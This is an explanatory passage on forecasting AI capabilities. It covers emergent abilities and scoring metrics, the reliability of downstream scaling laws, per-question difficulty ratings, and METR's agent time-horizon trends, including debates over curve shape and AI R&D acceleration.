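| Accuracy per step | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| All ten steps right | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The error per step falls steadily, halving with each model, but the score for whole answers rises from almost nothing to more than half within three models. Extending the first two models' whole-answer scores in a straight line gives a forecast of 0.21 for the third. Assuming that the error per step halves again gives 0.35, which is correct.

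Schaeffer and colleagues also blamed tests with too few problems. The first model in the table solves about 0.6% of problems. On a test with 100 problems, it would solve none more than half the time, and a researcher would then report that it lacked the ability. On a test with 10,000 problems, it would almost certainly solve some.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought the metric was an incomplete explanation, because some of the jumps occurred in classification tasks, which have no per-step probabilities to multiply, and because they could not use the loss to predict the scale at which the score would rise.

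*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues did not object to all-or-nothing scores in themselves. They argued that if emergence means unpredictability, an ability that becomes predictable under another metric was never emergent. This matters for forecasting, but the jump is still important. A model that gets eight steps in ten right is of little use to someone who needs a correct tax return, and it becomes useful rather suddenly. A forecaster who knows how the steps combine can use the smoother metric to predict when this will happen. The tenth power was easy to apply here only because the steps were assumed to be equally hard and independent.

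### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

In some cases the jump remains when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models saved at various points in training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Besides accuracy, they measured two continuous quantities, the probability the model gave to the correct choice and the Brier score of its probabilities. All three stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. They therefore proposed defining emergence by loss rather than by model size, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

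To do well on a multiple-choice exam, a model needs knowledge of the subject and must also have learned to answer with the letter of an option. Until it has learned this format, the probability it gives the right letter doesn't measure its knowledge of the subject. Learning the format probably accounts for at least part of the jump in MMLU scores.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that chance is another cause. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the order of its training examples. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they rarely see how much the results depend on the seed. Zhao and colleagues trained small models of many sizes, with hundreds of seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some models added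 the longer numbers well and others failed, though models of the same size differed only in their seeds.

As the models got larger, the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually. But the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained one model per size would therefore probably see a sudden jump, though with some seeds the scores rose smoothly. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any single digit.

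The models also had a true threshold, but at a smaller size than the usual jump. Single-layer models always failed on the longer numbers, however wide they were, even though they were perfect on numbers of the length they had trained on. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, though most three-layer models still failed.

To check this on real language models, Zhao and colleagues took the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and replaced the parameters in its last layers with random values. They trained 80 such copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, one cluster of copies stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more, where 25% is the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or higher. With a 1.5-billion-parameter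 version, this happened when MMLU questions made up only 10% of the mixture.

These experiments are much cheaper than training a leading model from scratch, so they do not show how much luck affects one. But they do show that even a perfect forecaster might have to give a probability instead of a single score. If a fifth of the runs at some size score 90% and the rest score zero, the average is 18%, but a company that trains its largest model only once will get either 90% or zero.

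### How often test scores follow a simple law

How common such irregular cases are matters more to a forecaster than whether they exist. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the results of an earlier study, by Gadre and colleagues, which had trained models of various sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. The most favourable case for a forecaster is a relation such as

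y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the score on the task, x is the loss on a chosen sample of text, and a, b and c are constants. The score then forms a straight line when plotted against e^(cx), and one can extend the line to larger models.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, followed such a line closely. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend. Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves and gave no numerical threshold for a good fit, so another analyst might count a few more or fewer.

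They also found that the same models, with the same test scores, could show different trends depending on which text they used to measure the loss. Some of the models were trained on C4 and some on RedPajama, two collections of text taken largely from the web. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on C4, models trained on either collection followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation. When they measured it on program code, the models trained on C4 seemed to score far higher at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training text looked better.

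Details of the test can also affect the results. Magnusson and colleagues ran a second study that included ten of the same tasks. CommonsenseQA gave a curve that changed direction in the first study and a clean law in the second. The studies used different architectures and prompts, and the first offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend, but its models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal one. Lourie and colleagues left out another task, SocialIQA, because the testing software had contained wrong answers.

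Some of the irregularity therefore comes from the measurements and some from the models. The 39% figure describes one set of tasks and fairly small models, and better methods might raise it, as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge. They compare the situation to the early days of neural networks, which were hard to train until researchers learned how. But a forecaster cannot tell from the loss law alone which tasks will scale predictably, and has to check each one. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues still held that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without removing it. They added that laws for test scores have all the tuning problems of laws for loss.

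### Equal loss and equal ability

Loss can be a good guide to ability in another way, even where no simple formula connects them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked whether two models that reach the same loss by different routes also do equally well on tests. They compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models, varying one feature of training at a time. In general, the loss on a test followed the loss on ordinary text according to

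L_test = K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where the two E terms are the lowest losses attainable and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could take in or the settings of the optimiser left the curve nearly unchanged. Even changing the architecture made little difference. Changing the training text moved the curve a great deal.

The table compares two architectures, Llama and Mamba, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, the design behind most language models, while Mamba processes text very differently.

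| Training text | Model | Average loss on ordinary text | Average loss on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

When trained on the same text, the two architectures never differ by more than 0.16 on the tests. The two Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same loss on ordinary text but differ by 0.74 on the tests. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on ordinary text but do worse on the tests than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

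This finding is compatible with the low success rate of simple laws. It implies that, for a given training text, the loss determines the ability, but the relation may have any shape, including a long flat stretch followed by a jump. A developer can therefore choose between two architectures by comparing their losses, without knowing what abilities either will have at a larger scale. Lourie and colleagues used the finding this way in their small-scale experiments.

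Because the training text must be the same, outsiders cannot make most of the comparisons they would like to. Companies train on different data and seldom disclose them, so nobody can infer from two companies' losses which model is more capable. A company also usually changes its training text from one model to the next. Even removing duplicate passages from the Pile shifted the curve slightly. The study covered only conventional training on next-token prediction, so its findings may not hold for models that have been trained further to act as assistants. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite work in which gradually adding layers during training changed the relationship between loss and accuracy.

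Another limit is that ability here means the loss on the correct answers, not the share of questions answered correctly. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, one Mamba model never did better than chance, but its loss on the correct answers still followed the law. Converting that loss to a percentage of correct answers brings back the problem of metrics. The addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that models can match on familiar problems and differ sharply on longer ones. An average over several broad tests may hide such differences.

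### Predicting test scores with a trained network

If no single formula fits all tasks, a forecaster can instead train a neural network to predict the scores. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 144 public training runs, in which other researchers had repeatedly tested models of six sizes on 66 tasks. The network receives a model's past scores on a task, the amount of compute between them, and the probability the model gave to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It then predicts the score at a later point in training, with an uncertainty range.

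In the tests, the network was given the first 20% of a run it had not trained on and predicted the scores in the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve, the S-shaped formula that researchers often use to relate loss to scores. The network did better even though Hu and colleagues gave the formula the true future loss, which no real forecaster would have. It also did better on 13 tasks that they had withheld from its training. The network also forecast scores for models of designs and sizes that its training runs did not include. On those models, the formula's error was about four times as large as on familiar ones.

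But the network also had an advantage, because its inputs included the run's earlier scores and the formula's did not. To separate the causes of the improvement, Hu and colleagues trained versions of the network with less information. About 90% of the improvement came from using past scores with a flexible predictor, and the remaining 10% came from the probabilities of individual tokens. Giving the network the average loss instead of those probabilities did not help, which suggests that averaging discards useful information.

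The network's average error also varied widely between tasks. On HellaSwag its predictions were off by about half a point on average, compared with 6.6 points for always predicting the typical score for that task. On BoolQ the corresponding errors were 5.3 and 7.0, so the network had learned little there. When predicting which of two runs would end with the higher score, it was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic formula and 50% for random guessing.

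Forecasting the rest of a training run from its first fifth is also a modest extrapolation. It covers a factor of five in compute, while OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a factor of 10,000. Hu and colleagues tested only multiple-choice tasks, on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

The network's success in predicting scores on new tasks and new designs is good evidence that a stable relation exists, even though one black box is predicting another. The trained network counts as an empirical law, although nobody can write it as a short formula.

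With the network, people lose any easy way to tell where the law stops holding. Kaplan and colleagues could compare two short formulas and see that they would contradict each other at a certain scale, but no one can check a network with 19.5 million parameters this way. Learned weather models illustrate the risk, since some forecast ordinary days very well but fail on record-breaking ones. The network's uncertainty estimates help somewhat. The ranges that should have contained 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%, but that too is a result about runs resembling those in the test. Hu and colleagues suggest studying what the network has learned to find better formulas. Until someone does, their experiment is stronger evidence that test scores are predictable than an account of how they behave.

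### Predicting the answer to a single question

A test score is itself an average, but a user usually wants to know whether a model will get one particular question right. Like the average performance of the imaginary self-driving cars, a score of 80% does not show which questions the model will get wrong.

Psychologists face a similar problem with people, and often explain many test results by a few underlying abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried this on a public collection of language model results. He found that the main "ability" the usual methods extracted largely reflected the model's size. His method, which treats size separately, predicted scores on unseen tests better. But all these methods infer abilities from the results of many models, so the inferred abilities can change when new models are added.

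Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, avoided this by rating the questions. They described 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, each rated on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven concern general capabilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five concern knowledge of broad fields. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth measure is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

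OpenAI's GPT-4o used the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Five people also rated a sample of the questions. Their ratings closely matched one another, and GPT-4o's ratings closely matched their consensus.

The scales separate sources of difficulty that a test score combines. In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a question that contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten are right. As in the ten-step problem, the question is much harder to get right than one addition, but it requires no more skill at arithmetic. On their scales, it rates higher for length and the same for quantitative reasoning.

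A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success on questions where no other demand is higher. For example, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding more hard questions to a test would lower the model's average score, but its ability would still be 4.3.

Comparing a model's abilities with the demands of a test explains some puzzling results. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, which contains olympiad problems, though both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem demands levels of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, while the hard olympiad problems demand about 4 and sometimes 5. A modest rise in demands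 near the model's own level is enough to make its score collapse.

To make forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and its only inputs were a question's 19 ratings. They compared this approach with two predictors that use the question's wording. One was a random forest that used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), and the other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task.

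The table gives two measures, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. Discrimination is the chance that a question the model got right received a higher forecast than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the typical gap between the forecast probability and the share of correct answers, so lower is better. For the new tasks, the researchers trained the predictors without any questions of that kind.

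| Predictor | Discrimination, familiar tasks | Discrimination, new tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Forecasting the model's average score for every question would give a discrimination of 0.5. On familiar tasks, the 19 ratings do as well as the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor for each language model, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. The ratings do better than the other two predictors when the tasks change. When the researchers left out whole benchmarks, the discrimination of the ratings fell to 0.75, and that of the other two fell much more. One would expect this if the ratings describe what makes questions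 hard in general, while the other predictors partly learn the wording that happened to go with hard questions in their training data.

A discrimination of 0.75 means that one pair in four is ranked in the wrong order, and this is the figure closest to a user's situation. The fall was largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. OpenAI's o1, the best model they tested, answered 84% of the questions correctly, so there were few failures to learn from. Today's models are considerably stronger and would need even harder questions. The scales also cover only text, and the questions rarely require a model to act over many steps.

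Part of the predictive power comes from features other than ability. Zhou and colleagues expected an important share of it to come from how unusual, long or guessable a question is. A good forecast is therefore weaker evidence that the abilities on the scales are real properties of the models, though the forecasts themselves are no worse.

People make forecasts of this kind whenever they decide whether to trust a model with a question. A question's difficulty for a person is often a misleading guide, because models can solve college-level mathematics and still make mistakes in basic arithmetic. The five human raters show that people can judge a question's demands quite consistently. A forecast also requires knowing how well a particular model handles each demand, which the random forest learned from thousands of the model's past answers. Zhou and colleagues compared the random forest with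 other programs, not with people, so it is unknown whether it predicts better than an experienced user. The case of Word in Context suggests that expertise alone doesn't guarantee a good forecast, since GPT-3's own developers misjudged what a model would need to pass the test.

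## The length of task an AI agent can complete

A language model answers a question in one go, but an AI agent may run a program, read the result and rewrite the code many times before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the same work. METR has found that any one agent succeeds less often on longer tasks, and that the task length at which the best agents succeed half the time has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Forecasts for next year's agents usually rely on both regularities, but the first is a property of one finished system, while the second depends on what an entire industry builds.

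### How METR measures the horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with 50% probability. To find it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Agents then attempt each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

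For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to these results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which one can rewrite as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and β = 1, an agent would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which in this example is one hour.

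According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often mistake the horizon for the time an agent can work alone. The people METR hires have no history with the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

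An agent with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on each task, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Length is therefore a coarse measure of difficulty and, like an average test score, doesn't show which particular tasks the agent will fail.

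### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simpler law for the fall in success. Suppose a task is a chain of small steps, the agent fails if it fails at any of them, and the chance of failure is the same for every minute that a person would need. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

p = 2^(−t/T)

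The agent's half-life, T, equals its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks should succeed on 49% of two-hour tasks.

Ord's curve has only one constant for each agent, where METR's has two, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. This makes Ord's model easy to test. It predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times as long as the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's first results, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

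The half-life model's prediction was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, whereas the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Under that model, the agent would fail about 6% of 27-minute tasks, compared with 20% on METR's curve.

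Some of this gap probably came from the fitting. Until March 2026, METR's program mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which generally lowered the 80% horizons. The logistic curve is also very sensitive to results on easy tasks. It predicts almost certain success on the shortest ones, so a few unexpected failures there flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

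The assumption of a constant failure rate also seems to be wrong. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines survive:

p = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

This is Ord's constant-rate model when κ is 1, but when κ is below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every agent. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this result and gave up the constant rate he had proposed nine months earlier. He puts κ at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for the people METR timed.

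The table applies the formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

| κ | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (half-life model) | 93 minutes | 4 minutes | 10% |
| 0.6 (most agents) | 44 minutes | 15 seconds | 24% |
| 0.37 (people) | 14 minutes | 0.2 seconds | 34% |

A lower κ means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. The figure of 0.2 seconds is absurd as a description of people, which shows that a curve fitted mainly to the middle of the range is unreliable at its ends. κ would have to be about 0.48 to match the reported 27 minutes. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a value closer to people's and was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate put it with the other agents, though he noted that there is little data on any single agent.

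The fits use only the length of each task and whether the agent succeeded, not when it went wrong, so they can't show whether agents recover from their mistakes as they work, or whether people do so better. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is 1 hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It would succeed on about 50% of three-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks, whereas an agent with a half-life of three hours on every task would succeed on only 2.5% of 16-hour tasks. Ord pointed out in 2025 that differences in ability between people could explain the human curve. GPT-5 completed many tasks either every time or never, which suggests that a mixture of easy and hard tasks explains much of the curve for agents.

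This also makes an 80% horizon ambiguous. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates the chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, which is roughly what METR computes, from the chance on a task picked at random. Both give the same horizon at 50%. At 80%, very hard tasks lower the average chance of success more than easy ones raise it, so the horizon for a random task is shorter, about a tenth as long in that analysis. Someone giving an agent a task of unknown difficulty needs the shorter horizon.

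METR has since compared about ten kinds of curve by removing one family of related tasks at a time, refitting the curves and predicting the agent's results on the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent predicted best. This partly supports Ord, since one number per agent may be enough to predict its success at other task lengths, but his formula gives the wrong ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. With the common slope and a correction for errors in the task lengths, Opus 4.6 had horizons of 7 hours 51 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 30 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.19. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues instead that the slope has been changing, and that agents' growth relative to people is therefore faster than exponential.

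The Weibull curve did almost as well as the logistic curve in METR's comparison. The choice between them hardly matters within the measured range, but Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long. Much useful work requires that level of reliability. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 tasks, but METR's set has about 230.

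### Forecasts from the growth of the horizon

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Extending that rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025 gives a forecast of 3.2 hours for February 2026. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the uncertainty in that estimate as 5 to 66 hours, so the forecast was below the range. The 2025 starting point was also uncertain, and the top of its interval, 94 minutes, gives a forecast of 5.1 hours, just inside the range. The horizon kept growing, as the trend implied, but almost certainly faster than the earlier rate.

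METR had already revised the rate in January 2026, when it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161, although the agents themselves had not changed. With the new tasks, the estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

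The trend line's starting date affected the doubling time even more than the tasks did. METR's doubling time was 196 days if the line began in 2019, 131 if it began in 2023 and 89 if it began in 2024. The next table projects growth at each rate for one year, starting from Opus 4.5's revised horizon of 5.3 hours.

| Data used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
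| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

Each of the three lines fitted its own data well enough to be defensible in January, but their forecasts differ by a factor of almost five after only a year.

People who followed the trend closely were also surprised. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting AI progress who now works at METR, made predictions for 2026 on 14 January. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, and Cotra wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that her software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative". The estimate was shaky, however. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public reduced it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of AI research tasks on which the agent did very well. Anthropic told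 METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

The next test was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) predicted a horizon of 16 hours before METR had measured it. He used a relation between horizon and overall capability score that had fitted 14 earlier models very closely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours by converting the model's gain on a different capability index into 2.86 doublings of the horizon.

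METR could not settle the matter because none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours. A horizon of 87 hours would only have been an extrapolation of a curve beyond the data. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its *Progress Report December* (2026) had already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents could do most of it.

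METR therefore added much longer tasks and published the new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the forecast from the 131-day rate was very close, while the forecasts from the other two rates were off by a factor of about two, one too high and the other too low. The agreement is encouraging, but some of it may be luck because the new tasks differ from those behind the January forecast.

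Agents did worse when METR tried them on tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which would explain why coding has improved faster than this kind of work. A longer horizon on checkable tasks is therefore a poor basis for predicting when an agent will choose a good research question.

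### Whether progress is speeding up

The doubling time stays constant only if developers keep improving their models at a constant relative rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared several trend curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

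METR also looked for acceleration inside Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing staff for about eleven weeks up to late October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

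METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, though METR considers that share very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them around twelve times faster. METR gave these answers little weight because they took little effort and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's.

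The finding has other weaknesses, most of which METR itself pointed out. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than they should. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes him as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

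If time horizons had also started growing twice as fast, their doubling time would have fallen from about four months to about two. The public estimates fell much less, from 131 days (about 4.3 months) in January to 3.6 months in November. One reason may be that METR's figure for Anthropic includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos.

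An acceleration caused by AI would make the trend much harder to extend. An exponential trend has a constant doubling time, but the doubling time would shrink if better agents shortened the time it takes to build the next ones. Suppose one doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together would then take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, after which the formula gives an infinite horizon. Something would have to break the pattern before then, perhaps a shortage of chips or a limit on how fast experiments can run, and past data on horizons would not help predict when.

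### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. A program has to be able to score every task, which rules out most open-ended work. The tasks involve no other agents, and few of them have penalties for mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. He adds that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of people close to METR.

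METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of having a program check it. METR responds that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, though from very different levels. That is a fair defence of the growth rate, but because the levels differ so much, the horizon in software is a poor guide to the horizon in, for example, accounting.

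Errors in the human times matter less if they are by the same factor at every task length. If the people METR hired took twice as long as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would still be right. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the doubling time. Suppose METR's 10-minute tasks are timed correctly, but its 10-hour tasks really take 5 hours. A rise in the horizon from 10 minutes to 10 hours, which looks like 5.9 doublings, would then be only 4.9, and a doubling time measured as 131 days should have been 158.

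METR thinks it has probably overestimated the lengths of its longest tasks. In the January 2026 set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It found that four fifths of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and when estimates are this noisy, the longest ones tend to be too high. The original set also had few tasks at the lengths where agents were improving. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 between one and four hours, the range that the best agents passed through in 2025.

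In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts from METR's chart with data on how companies use agents, and concludes that the forecasts greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can do. He also finds that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, he says, the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that agents could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than it would have if METR's trend had continued.

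OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If the typical task takes a person three hours, the half-life model gives a 50% horizon of 2.7 hours for October, and the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives 2.5 hours. Either is about a fifteenth of a work week. Naam is therefore right that the level of the horizon for a company's own research cannot be read off METR's chart.

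Naam's claim about growth is harder to judge, because the implied growth rate depends on the shape of the curve. Under the half-life model, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months implies a doubling time of 7.6 months, about half METR's recent rate of growth. Under the Weibull curve, the same rise implies a doubling time of 4.6 months, close to METR's rate in January. The choice of curve may affect Naam's comparison differently, because he uses a different success rate and a shorter period. Staff may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

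In the same data, success varied widely with the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. A manager at OpenAI who knew the kind of task could forecast whether an agent would succeed much better than one who knew only that the task would take a person an afternoon.

*Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025), gave agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Agents have therefore improved quickly on work outside METR's tasks too, and Witkin's view that we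 can learn almost nothing about real work from those tasks is too strong.

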